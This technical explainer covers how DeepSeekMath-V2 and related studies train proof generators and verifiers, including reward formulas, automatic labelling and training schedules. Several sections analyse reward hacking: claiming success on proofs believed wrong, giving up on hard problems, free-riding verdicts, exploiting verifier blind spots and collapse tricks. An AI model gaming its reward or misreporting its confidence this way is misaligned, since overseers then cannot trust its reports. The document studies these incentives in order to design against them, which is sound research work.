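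DeepSeek couldn't get the same benefit just by squaring the error, because its scale allows only three scores and the middle one, 0.5, means "minor errors". Under a quadratic rule, a generator that gave its proof a 25% to 75% chance of passing would report 0.5, even if it assigned no probability to minor errors. Reporting confidence separately from the score would avoid this confusion.

The meta-verifier's score adds a bias towards claiming success, because admitting an error earns nothing for the self-analysis if the error isn't real. Suppose the generator estimates that its proof has a 40% chance of passing, but it has only a 50% chance of locating the error if there is one. Claiming success earns an average of 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096 for the self-analysis, while admitting an error earns 0.24 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.072, so the generator should claim success even though it estimates that the proof is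 probably wrong.

### When giving up earns more

A generator could also earn the 0.24 by writing an obviously incomplete proof and accurately scoring it 0, but a generator that can judge its own work earns more on average by making a serious attempt. Suppose the attempt has a 10% chance of passing, and the generator reports an error either way, locating it correctly whenever there is one. Its average reward is then 0.76 × 0.1 + 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.292.

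The result changes if the generator is bad at finding its own errors. If it names the right fault only half the time, the average falls to 0.076 + 0.108 = 0.184, which is less than the 0.24 it would get for giving up. Claiming success would earn only 0.10. At this skill level, giving up is the better strategy whenever the chance of a correct proof is below about 19%, because an empty proof is easy to criticise accurately, while a serious attempt may contain an error that the generator can't find.

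Damani and colleagues identify a related danger in replacing their squared error with a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit. A model could then do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. That would earn 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

Shao and colleagues don't report that their generator gave up in this way, and its contest results show that it can't have done so generally. They also prompt the model to give the best solution it can. But even if the reward for self-analysis rose during training, the generator could still have given up on the hardest training problems, because failed proofs that are easy to judge would also raise that reward.

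### Training a model only to check its answers

Shao and colleagues don't report a run without the self-analysis term, so the best evidence on whether such training helps comes from problems with known answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme version that rewards the model for judging its solutions but not for solving the problem.

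The researchers used three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In each training step, the model solves a set of problems, and a program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the stored one. The model then reads a problem and one of its own solutions and judges whether the answer is correct, and GRPO rewards it for matching the label. The researchers dropped problems for which every attempt was wrong, and used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions so that the model couldn't get much reward by always giving the same verdict.

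The table compares this method with ordinary training on solving problems, after 1,000 steps of each. The last column shows how well the trained models judge solutions written by a different model.

| Model size | Rewarded for | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Tokens per answer | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5 billion | Checking | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
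| 3 billion | Solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3 billion | Checking | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | Solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7 billion | Checking | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

The models trained only on checking solved about as many problems as those trained on solving, and their answers were shorter. Training on solving made verdicts more accurate only for the largest model, which started at 64.5%. The smallest model's accuracy stayed close to its initial 45.6%, and the middle model's fell from 59.8%.

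Chen and colleagues think the models learned to notice their own errors while solving a problem. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue. The model trained on checking recovered from them more often than the one trained on solving.

Training on checking may also match training on solving because both use the same labels, so a model that learns which of its answers are correct also gets information about how to solve the problems. Matching is also easier when training on solving produces little improvement. On MATH-500, a set of 500 contest-style problems, a majority vote of the smallest model's answers was right 52.2% of the time before training, 54.2% after training on solving and 55.2% after training on checking.

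Chen and colleagues also combined the two tasks in several ways:

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Both tasks in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Checking first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

DeepSeek's procedure has elements of all three combinations. The generator starts from a trained verifier, the two kinds of training alternate over several rounds, and the generator's reward includes the self-analysis in every step. In this comparison, alternating worked best, and combining the tasks in every step helped only the smallest model. DeepSeek's generator may therefore have benefited more from its training as a verifier than from the 0.24 weight on self-analysis in its reward. However, the differences are small, and so are some of the benchmarks, with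 only 30 problems in each AIME set.

### A solution and a verdict in one response

*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward much closer to DeepSeek's. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a verdict on that answer in one response, and a program checks both the answer and the verdict.

| Answer and verdict | FABSVer reward | DeepSeek's reward for the equivalent proof |
|---|---|---|
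| Correct, called correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct, called incorrect | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Incorrect, called incorrect | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Incorrect, called correct | 0 | 0 |

The larger penalty for rejecting a correct answer makes claiming success more attractive. If the answer is correct with probability p, claiming success earns p on average and admitting failure earns 0.25 + 0.25p. The model should therefore claim success whenever p is above one third. Under DeepSeek's formula, the threshold is one half when the generator can always name the right fault.

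Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on the harder problems of the MATH dataset. They compared the results with published figures for training on answers alone and for RISE, which trains the model to judge its solutions in a separate response. The table shows averages over five benchmarks. Its last column, calculated from FABSVer's results, gives the accuracy of the best constant verdict, which is to call every answer on a benchmark correct or every answer incorrect, whichever is right more often.

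| Model size | Problems solved: answers only / RISE / FABSVer | Correct verdicts: answers only / RISE / FABSVer | Best constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% / 24.4% / 26.6% | 26.8% / 74.5% / 79.8% | 76.1% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% / 33.5% / 33.9% | 35.8% / 74.3% / 77.0% | 73.1% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% / 42.9% / 44.1% | 46.6% / 69.2% / 73.7% | 68.1% |

The models trained on answers alone gave correct verdicts only slightly more often than they solved problems, as we would expect if they called nearly every answer correct. Rewarding the verdict removed most of that overclaiming without reducing the number of problems solved.

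The high verdict scores exaggerate how well the models can tell right answers from wrong ones. On the 2024 AIME, the smallest FABSVer model solved 4.6% of the problems and gave the right verdict 91.7% of the time, but it would have been right 95.4% of the time if it had rejected every answer. Results on MATH-500 are more convincing. The largest model solved 77.4% of the problems and gave the right verdict 88.3% of the time, compared with 77.4% if it had accepted every answer.

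FABSVer took 51% to 71% of the GPU time that RISE needed, because it doesn't generate a second response. Its advantage in solving problems comes from a change to the penalty that GRPO usually includes to keep the model close to its starting version. Pan and colleagues reset that reference point every four passes through the data. Without the resets, the FABSVer models solved 25.6%, 33.3% and 42.6% of the problems, about the same as RISE for the two larger sizes.

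Early in training, the models called almost every answer correct. Their verdicts seemed to improve only because more of their answers were right, which Pan and colleagues call free-riding. The models learned to recognise errors only later, when their answers stopped improving quickly. The same could happen with DeepSeek's reward, because a generator that always claims success earns the full 0.24 every time its proof passes.

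Each of these methods has the model judge one solution at a time. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that scores given this way lack a common scale and are often too high for plausible but wrong solutions. They trained a model to compare pairs of its own solutions instead. They report gains of 7% to 9% over training on individual scores when the model picks its best solution. A generator could make such comparisons when choosing among finished proofs, but not when analyzing a single proof.

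### From known answers to proofs

The studies by Chen and Pan suggest that in models with up to 7 billion parameters, rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably teach self-assessment, but rewarding accurate verdicts does, usually with little or no loss in the accuracy of the answers. Chen and colleagues note that they don't know whether the benefits continue in larger models, and DeepSeek's model is far larger.

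Neither study tests a reward based on a learned verifier. Comparing a model's answer with a stored correct answer catches every wrong answer, so a model that admits its answer is wrong always gets credit for the admission. When a learned verifier grades proofs, the generator loses reward for admitting an error that the verifier missed, and this may happen more often as the generator's proofs improve.

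Comparing a solution with a stored answer also doesn't test its reasoning. For example, a model could simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s, which gives the correct answer by an invalid method. Under FABSVer's reward, the model would earn 0.50 for honestly rejecting this solution and 1.00 for calling it correct. This training can therefore teach a model to approve reasoning that a proof verifier has to reject. Neither study checks the reasons for a verdict, whereas DeepSeek's formula includes a meta-verifier that does.

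*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tested models as judges of their own work, showing them either only the final answer or the full reasoning. As training made the models better at solving problems, they also got better at judging final answers, but they could get worse at judging the full reasoning. For mathematics and programming, they still gave better verdicts when they saw the reasoning than when they saw only the answer.

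A direct test for proofs could be run by training two generators with the same verifier, one with the self-analysis term and one without. Mathematicians would then mark both the proofs and the self-analyses, paying particular attention to flawed proofs that the verifier had accepted. The formula implies that the generator trained with the term would claim success more often on those proofs as it learned to anticipate the verifier's mistakes.

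## Labelling hard proofs automatically with more verifier compute

A generator trained against a verifier learns to avoid the errors the verifier catches, so a growing share of its remaining errors are ones the verifier misses. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. If 80% of flawed proofs have obvious errors and the rest have subtle ones, it rejects 74% of the flawed proofs. Once the generator has improved and only 20% of flawed proofs have obvious errors, the same verifier rejects only 26% of them. To catch more of the remaining errors, the verifier has to train on the new proofs, each of which needs a reliable score.

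Shao and colleagues first relied on mathematicians for these scores, but scoring took longer as the problems got harder and the errors subtler. To speed it up, they ran the verifier several times on each proof and gave the mathematicians its lists of possible faults. They noticed that more runs were more likely to turn up a real fault, and that the mathematicians were now mostly checking reported faults, which is the meta-verifier's job. So they automated the whole process.

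Running a verifier many times on the same proof lets it produce labels that are better than its individual judgments. If it finds a flaw in only one run out of ten, a single score will usually be wrong, but 64 runs will almost certainly find the flaw at least once. Training on these labels then teaches the verifier to find such flaws in a single run.

### The labelling rule

The procedure has three settings, n, m and k:

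1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports faults (a score of 0 or 0.5), the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no reported fault is confirmed in any of the n analyses, the label is 1.
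5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

The table applies these rules to five proofs, with n = 8 and k = 2.

| Scores in the eight analyses | Valid analyses among those reporting faults | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Eight 1s | None to check | 1 |
| Six 1s, two 0s | Both | 0 |
| Six 1s, two 0.5s | Neither | 1 |
| Seven 1s, one 0 | The 0 | None |
| Four 1s, three 0.5s, one 0 | The three 0.5s | None |

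In the second row, two analyses outweigh six, whereas a majority vote would have labelled the flawed proof correct. In the last row, three valid analyses support a label of 0.5, but if we read the rule literally, one invented fatal fault prevents it. Shao and colleagues don't specify how to count an analysis that mixes real and invented faults. The meta-verifier would normally score such an analysis 0.5.

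The m assessments reduce random errors by the meta-verifier. Suppose the verifier reports a nonexistent fault in 10% of its analyses of a sound proof, and a single meta-verification wrongly confirms such a fault 20% of the time. A majority of five confirms it 5.8% of the time, so the share of analyses with a wrongly confirmed fault falls from 2% to about 0.6%. But if the fault is plausible enough that a single meta-verification confirms it 60% of the time, a majority of five confirms it 68% of the time.

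With n = 64 and m = 5, labelling a proof takes from 64 model calls if no analysis reports a fault to 384 if all of them do.

### A worked example with independent runs

Suppose n = 64 and each run has a 10% chance of finding a proof's fatal flaw and having it confirmed. If the runs are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%. At least three succeed with probability 96%.

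A higher threshold k makes the pipeline less likely to label sound proofs as flawed. Suppose each run on a sound proof has a 0.5% chance of producing an invented fatal fault that the meta-verifier confirms. The pipeline would then mislabel 27% of sound proofs with k = 1, but 0.4% with k = 3.

The table shows all the outcomes for k = 3, including those for a flaw that is harder to find.

| Proof | Chance of a confirmed fault per run | Labelled 1 | No label | Labelled 0 |
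|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, easier to detect | 10% | 0.1% | 3.8% | 96.1% |
| Flawed, harder to detect | 2% | 27.4% | 58.9% | 13.7% |
| Sound | 0.5% | 72.6% | 27.0% | 0.4% |

With the higher threshold, however, 27% of sound proofs get no label. More runs would help with the harder flaw, but k would have to rise too, because with 256 runs and k still at 3, the pipeline would label 14% of sound proofs as flawed.

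### Flaws that no run can find

The example assumes that the verifier has some chance of finding each flaw. If it has no chance of finding a flaw, the pipeline treats the proof like a sound one, no matter how large n is.

Suppose that of 1,000 proofs, 500 are sound, 450 have a flaw that each run finds 10% of the time, and 50 have a flaw that no run can find. With the same settings, the pipeline would give about 400 of them a label of 1, and about 37 of those would be flawed, almost all from the group of 50. Increasing n wouldn't reduce that group's share of the proofs labelled 1, because any extra invented faults would remove sound proofs and proofs from that group at the same rate.

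Real runs can be far from this ideal, as they were for the verifier that Kong and colleagues trained. A single run accepted 81.4% of sound proofs and rejected 77.0% of flawed ones. If the runs were independent and every proof equally hard to judge, requiring all eight of eight runs to accept would change these rates to 19% and practically 100%. The actual rates were 79.4% and 85.0%, so about 15% of the flawed proofs passed all eight runs. The verifier mostly repeats its verdict on a given proof.

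Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, found a similar limit with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They set a threshold for the share of runs that must reject a proof, chosen so that the verifier rejected at most 5% of valid proofs. Going from 16 runs to 64 changed the true negative rate from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam problems and left it at 35.6% on research-level problems. Extra runs give a more precise estimate of how often the model rejects each proof, but they can't separate a flawed proof from a sound one that the model rejects equally often.

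Retraining the verifier with a different random seed would probably not remove the shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied judges of general chatbot responses and found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Different models also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Neither study used proofs, so the exact figures may not carry over.

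### How wrong labels train the next verifier

A wrong label can make the next verifier even less likely to find a flaw it already tends to miss. Suppose the pipeline labels a fatally flawed proof 1, and the verifier writes 16 analyses of it during training. One finds the flaw and gives the proof 0, while the other 15 find no faults and give it 1. The correct analysis earns a reward of 0 and an advantage of −3.87, while each of the others earns a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.26, so training discourages the correct analysis and reinforces the other 15.

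Correct labels on other proofs with the same kind of flaw have the opposite effect. With n = 64 and k = 3, the pipeline labels such proofs 0 more often than 1 only if each run has more than about a 2.4% chance of finding the flaw. If the chance is lower, the labels mostly train the verifier to overlook the flaw. The pipeline could thus make a verifier much better at finding errors it sometimes notices and worse at finding those it hardly ever does. Shao and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

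Nie and colleagues measured the effect of careless labels in a related setting. They trained a model to decide whether a reported error was serious enough to invalidate a proof. For one version, the training labels counted every error reported in a flawed proof as serious. For the other, they counted such an error only if at least three of five checks with access to a reference solution confirmed it. With wrongful rejections limited to 5%, the extra checking raised the true negative rate from 84.8% to 89.6% on Putnam problems, from 82.6% to 83.2% on the contest solutions in *Hard2Verify*, and from 60.0% to 62.3% on research-level problems. This kind of check isn't possible for open problems, which have no reference solutions.

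### The evidence for DeepSeek's labels

In DeepSeek's last two training iterations, the automatic pipeline replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks confirmed its labels "aligned well with expert judgments". They don't report an agreement rate, how many labels they checked, the values of n, m and k, or how many proofs the pipeline left unlabelled.

Even a high overall agreement rate could hide flaws that the pipeline cannot detect. In the example with 1,000 proofs, the pipeline assigns about 834 labels, and experts who made no mistakes would agree with 95% of them. This is similar to the 94.3% agreement that Yang and colleagues report for the accepted parts of their machine-labelled corpus. Yet 9% of the proofs labelled 1 would be flawed, and every label given to a proof with an undetectable flaw would be wrong. Separate agreement rates for each label,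 particularly for proofs labelled 1, would be more informative.

Formal proof software can label proofs without relying on the verifier's judgments. *LeanPRM* uses Lean to label 152,005 steps in 10,634 natural-language proofs without human annotation. With the same training method and budget, verifiers trained on these labels beat verifiers trained on existing human-labelled data on four of five benchmarks. Translating each proof into formal language is difficult. The labels can be wrong if the translation changes the argument, and proofs that are hard to translate may be missing from the data.

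### Rejecting a proof after one objection

Pessimistic verification accepts a proof only if every verifier run accepts it, which is similar to DeepSeek's labelling rule with k = 1 and no meta-verifier. Extra runs can only add objections, so they tend to catch more flawed proofs but also reject more sound ones, as *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) explains.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared three versions of this method:

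- **Simple:** the verifier checks the whole proof several times in parallel.
- **Vertical:** the verifier splits the proof into short chunks and checks each one once, with the whole proof available as context.
- **Progressive:** the verifier checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops at the end of any round in which it finds an error.

Majority voting hardly improved results in their tests, because it misses any flaw that only a minority of runs find. The progressive version gave the best balance of accuracy and cost. The table compares it with one check and with 12 parallel checks of the whole proof. Token counts include input tokens, weighted by their lower price.

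| Verifier and method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one check | 78 | 2,976 | $0.0060 |
| GPT-5-mini, 12 checks | 87 | 35,676 | $0.0714 |
| GPT-5-mini, progressive | 85 | 7,147 | $0.0143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one check | 52 | 3,089 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 12 checks | 77 | 40,667 | $0.0175 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, progressive | 79 | 11,680 | $0.0049 |

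On 1,000 expert-graded olympiad solutions, the progressive method raised the share of incorrect proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% (inferred from the published scores) to 81.6%. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 91.7% to 85.0%.

Some of those wrongful rejections may have been right. Huang and colleagues read samples of proofs that the experts had marked correct and the progressive method had rejected:

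| Verifier | Proofs reviewed | Critical error | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, many rejections pointed to critical errors that the original graders had missed. The samples are small, and the researchers were judging their own method's rejections, so an independent review would be more convincing. For the weakest model, nearly all the rejections were unjustified. With that model, a pessimistic rule would mislabel many sound proofs unless a meta-verifier first removed the invented faults.

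The rule can also be too strict for stronger models. Nie and colleagues tested it with 16 runs of gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5-mini. On Putnam and research-level problems, both models rejected more than 10% of the valid proofs. On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5-mini rejected none of the valid proofs and 82.9% of the flawed ones, so how often the rule rejects valid proofs depends heavily on which proofs are being checked.

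### Where to spend expert time

Some proofs still need a human reader. Nie and colleagues consider a case in which experts read every proof that the verifier passes and valid proofs are rare. If p is the share of candidate proofs that are valid, TNR is the true negative rate and FNR is the share of valid proofs that the verifier wrongly rejects, the expected amount of reading is:

reviews per valid proof found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

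They therefore set a limit on FNR, so that the verifier doesn't discard too many of the rare valid proofs, and then maximize TNR. Their method, OSVerify, has a model look for errors in the whole proof and in smaller parts of it. OSVerify then uses separate model calls to classify each reported error 16 times as imaginary, minor or substantial. The verifier rejects the proof if the share of "substantial" votes for any error reaches a threshold.

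The table applies the formula to their Putnam results with gpt-oss-120b, assuming that 2% of candidates are valid and that the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones.

| Verifier | True negative rate | Reviews per valid proof found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50 |
| Vote of 16 runs on the whole proof | 38.4% | 33 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 16 |
| OSVerify with additional training | 89.6% | 6 |

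The Putnam results probably exaggerate the benefit of training. All the valid proofs in that test are official solutions and models wrote all the flawed ones, so a verifier could partly rely on style to tell them apart. On *Hard2Verify*, where models wrote both kinds, OSVerify raised the true negative rate from 69.2% to 84.7%, but additional training lowered it slightly to 83.2%. On the research-level problems, the corresponding rates were 35.9%, 58.0% and 62.3%.

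These results offer some support for DeepSeek's claim that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. On the research-level problems, gpt-oss-120b ranked a randomly chosen flawed proof as more suspect than a valid one 68% of the time. When it judged individual reported errors, it ranked a substantial error above a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time. However, another model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which reported errors were substantial, so the 90% partly measures agreement between models.

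Experts can also help set the rejection threshold. Nie and colleagues chose one using 100 proofs known to be valid, aiming to wrongly reject at most 5%. On new Putnam proofs, OSVerify rejected 2 of 50 valid proofs and 45 of 58 flawed ones. Voting on the whole proof rejected nothing under the same 5% limit, because even a unanimous vote to reject wasn't reliable enough.

Producing training labels is a different problem, because a false acceptance wastes an expert's time and also trains the next verifier to repeat the mistake. DeepSeek's researchers either discard proofs with too few confirmed faults for a label or send them to experts. Kong and colleagues send experts the proofs on which repeated verifier runs disagree. Both approaches use experts for uncertain cases, where their judgment is likely to change the label. But if every run accepts a flawed proof, neither approach sends it to an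 expert.

To find those errors, experts would also have to read a random sample of the proofs labelled 1. In the example with 1,000 proofs, about 37 of the 400 proofs labelled 1 are flawed, so a random sample of 50 would contain at least one flawed proof about 99% of the time.

The experts in such a check would need to read carefully, because they miss errors too. When Nie and colleagues re-examined *Hard2Verify*, they relabelled 5 of its 42 supposedly valid solutions as invalid. One of these claimed that if a rectangle is cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, the pieces must be parallel strips. A wide rectangle on top of two narrower ones side by side is a counterexample, because the cut between the lower two ends in the middle of the wide one's bottom side, where only two corners meet.

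## The full DeepSeekMath-V2 training cycle and its results

DeepSeek trained the verifier and the generator in turn over several iterations. Each iteration follows the same order:

1. Reinforcement learning improves the verifier on proofs whose scores are already known.
2. The generator starts from the verifier's checkpoint, a saved copy of its parameters.
3. Reinforcement learning improves the generator, with the verifier's proof score as the main reward.
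4. Rejection fine-tuning merges both abilities into one checkpoint, from which the next iteration's verifier starts.

In the first iteration, the verifier started from a version of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on math and programming problems. Shao and colleagues don't give the number of iterations. There must have been at least three, because the first used expert scores and the last two used automatic labels instead of human ones.

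The fourth step is necessary because a model may get worse at judging proofs during a long phase of learning to write them. In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes many responses, a filter discards the poor ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. A training set with both good proofs and good proof analyses can teach one model both tasks. The paper doesn't describe the filter. If the filter relied on the verifier's scores, it would have kept some flawed proofs that the verifier had wrongly accepted, and the next verifier would have started from a model trained to imitate them.

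### Alternating or updating both at once

Freezing the verifier keeps it from becoming more lenient while the generator trains. Training the verifier first also makes its scores useful by the time the generator starts to depend on them. But the verifier can't learn from the new proofs until the next iteration.

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared alternating and joint updates in a game. Several players each use a document to write and solve a mathematics problem, but one player, the "spy", receives a version with some information removed. The players then read each other's work and vote on who the spy is. A correct vote earns a reward. Each player's reward for the written work falls as more players vote against them, so the votes serve as a learned measure of quality.

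The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with both schedules and tested it on ordinary mathematics problems:

| Benchmark | Before training | Both roles in every epoch | One role per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.5% | 76.8% | 93.4% |
| MATH-500 | 68.2% | 53.1% | 79.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Minerva | 42.3% | 33.1% | 47.8% |
| Average | 42.4% | 35.3% | 50.8% |

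Joint training made the model worse than it had been at the start. Wang and colleagues explain that unreliable early votes reward the wrong work, which makes the work worse and gives the voters poorer examples to learn from. Alternating breaks this cycle by improving the voters first. The same argument applies to a proof verifier, although proof training lacks one advantage of the game, where the voters' labels are always correct because the spy's identity is known.

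Leaving the verifier unchanged for too long also causes problems. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes models that keep training on the problems they are being tested on. Freezing the verifier lowered results on all five benchmarks, and the frozen verifier's error rate rose as the generator improved. Updating the verifier and generator together worked best in that setting, so joint training doesn't always fail.

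Singh and colleagues also made joint training work, but only after fixing two ways it could collapse. They trained one model to write programs and compare pairs of them, updating it for both tasks in the same step. Software tests determined which programs were correct. In the first collapse, the model gave every program a score near 0.5, which is never very wrong but doesn't distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. The researchers fixed this by rewarding a score only if it was within 0.2 of the true value, so a correct program's score earns credit at 0.9 but not at 0.5.

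The second kind of collapse affected the programs themselves, because a model rewarded for recognising bad programs can make the task easier by writing empty ones. Singh and colleagues therefore trained the model to compare only pairs that contained at least one correct program. With both fixes and the same budget of eight responses per problem, it wrote correct programs more often than a model trained only to write them.

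DeepSeek's separate training phases mostly remove the incentive for the second collapse, because the verifier's reward doesn't affect the generator's training. A weaker form of that incentive remains in the self-analysis reward, which can favor giving up on hard problems.

### RL Tango

*RL Tango* (2025), from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, comes close to simultaneous training. It uses two separate 7-billion-parameter models and updates the verifier once after every three generator updates, whereas DeepSeek completes a whole phase of training before switching. Tango trains the verifier for 40 steps before the generator begins training, so that the verifier can learn the output format and become reasonably accurate.

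The verifier marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, then judges the solution as a whole. It is rewarded when its final judgment matches a check of the answer, and it gets a bonus for following the format. It receives no labels for individual steps.

The generator gets one reward for a correct final answer and another for its steps. In a solution with K steps, each step the verifier accepts earns 1/K and each step it rejects earns −1/K. If the verifier rejects only step 7 of a ten-step solution, that step earns −0.1 and the other nine earn 0.1 each. The step rewards can therefore treat different parts of a solution differently, which a single proof score can't do. The training program normalizes the two rewards separately and combines them:

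advantage = (1 − α) × answer advantage + α × step advantage

With GRPO, α starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.001, so the verifier has the most influence early, when the generator is still trying different approaches, and less later, when the generator has had more time to learn to exploit it.

The table compares Tango with ordinary GRPO after 200 generator steps:

| Training | Average on five mathematics benchmarks | Average on four other reasoning benchmarks |
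|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.8% | 52.8% |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 37.0% | 57.6% |
| GRPO with Tango | 46.1% | 61.1% |

On MATH-500, Tango matched ordinary GRPO's 200-step accuracy after 60 generator steps, or about 120 training steps counting the verifier's warm-up and its 20 updates during that time. The verifier also improved at finding errors in individual solution steps. On ProcessBench, a set of solutions with marked errors, it scored 43.9, against 32.6 for the instruction-tuned version of the model it started from and 45.5 for a mathematics model about ten times its size.

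The verifier was also prone to collapse. Most of the generator's early solutions were wrong, so the verifier quickly learned to reject everything. Tango counters this by weighting each example in inverse proportion to the square root of its class's size, which gives more weight to examples from the rarer class. If 10 solutions are correct and 90 are wrong, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one. In total, the wrong solutions then outweigh the correct ones by three to one instead of nine to one.

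To test whether both models need to keep learning, the researchers trained smaller versions on a simple task, joining the last letters of the words in a list. With the generator frozen, the verifier soon stopped improving. With the verifier frozen, the generator made no progress for the first 20 steps and ended up less accurate than one trained without a verifier. The frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, so this is evidence against using a poor verifier but doesn't show whether freezing a good one would cause the same problems. DeepSeek freezes its verifier only after training it.

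Under GRPO, at least 90% of the weight in the advantage for Tango's generator goes to the known answer, which also limits the damage from verifier mistakes. A proof generator lacks this protection. In DeepSeek's training, the verifier's mistakes directly affect the main reward, so improving the verifier first matters more. But none of these studies compares the two schedules on proofs.

### Sequential refinement

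After training, DeepSeekMath-V2 can use its verification ability to improve its own proofs. A response can have at most 128,000 tokens, which may not be enough to prove a hard problem and fix every fault the model finds in the proof. Sequential refinement therefore spreads the work over several responses. The model writes a proof with a self-analysis, then receives both in a new prompt and tries to fix the reported faults. This repeats until the model gives its own proof a score of 1 or has made eight attempts.

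Shao and colleagues tested this on the 31 problems of the IMO Shortlist 2024, from which the organisers chose that year's contest problems. They ran 32 independent threads per problem, or up to 7,936 attempts in total. The final verifier analysed each resulting proof 32 times, and a majority vote determined its score. They then calculated two results:

- Pass@1 is the average score of the final proofs from all the threads.
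- Best@32 is the score of one proof per problem, chosen because the generator rated it highest.

Suppose 8 of the 32 threads for a problem end with a proof that scores 1 and the rest end with proofs that score 0. Pass@1 is 0.25, the same as the average score from picking a thread at random. If selecting by the generator's own ratings yields one of the eight good proofs, Best@32 is 1.

Pass@1 rose substantially as the limit on attempts increased from one to eight, and Best@32 was well above Pass@1. Shao and colleagues conclude that the generator can reliably tell good proofs from flawed ones. However, the proofs it selected were graded by the same verifier whose scores it had learned to predict, so the results show only that the two models agree. If both miss an error, the thread stops and the flawed proof counts as a success.

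### High-compute search

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek ran many attempts in parallel and checked each of them repeatedly. One model, the final generator, did all the writing and all the checking. The search works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times.
2. It ranks the proofs by their average score and keeps the best 64.
3. It pairs each of these proofs with eight of its analyses, chosen at random but with priority for those that report faults.
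4. For each of the 512 pairs, it writes an improved proof, which joins the pool of candidates.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to 16 rounds, or stops as soon as a proof passes all 64 checks.

The priority rule makes use of objections that a majority vote would ignore. If 60 analyses give a proof a 1 and four report a gap, the average is still about 0.94 or higher and the proof ranks highly. But the eight selected analyses can include all four objections, in which case half of the revisions would be attempts to repair the gap.

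If every new proof gets 64 analyses, a search that runs for all 16 rounds produces more than 8,000 proofs and half a million analyses for one problem. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the procedure but gives different default settings for it, with 128 initial proofs and only the best 32 selected for revision.

Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks is a form of pessimistic verification, but a flawed proof can still pass because the search tests so many proofs. If each independent check has a 10% chance of finding a proof's flaw, that proof has only a 0.1% chance of passing all 64, but among 512 such proofs there is a 45% chance that at least one passes.

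The verifier can also reject sound proofs by inventing faults. If it invented a fault in 5% of its analyses of sound proofs, only about 4% of those proofs would pass all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues don't describe a separate meta-verification step in the search, so the search relies on the verifier having learned during training not to invent faults.

### Results graded by DeepSeek's own verifier

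The table lists the published results, how the model produced its proofs, and who graded them. CMO is the Chinese national olympiad. *IMO-ProofBench* is a set of 60 problems from Google DeepMind, half Basic and half Advanced. The Advanced half is designed to match full IMO papers.

| Test | Method | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house problems | Single attempts | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas | Final verifier |
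| IMO Shortlist 2024 | Sequential refinement | Better scores with more attempts | Final verifier |
| IMO 2025 | High-compute search | 5 of 6 problems solved (83.3%) | Experts |
| CMO 2024 | High-compute search | 4 of 6 solved, one in part (73.8%) | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 | High-compute search | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| *IMO-ProofBench* Basic | High-compute search | 99.0% | Experts |
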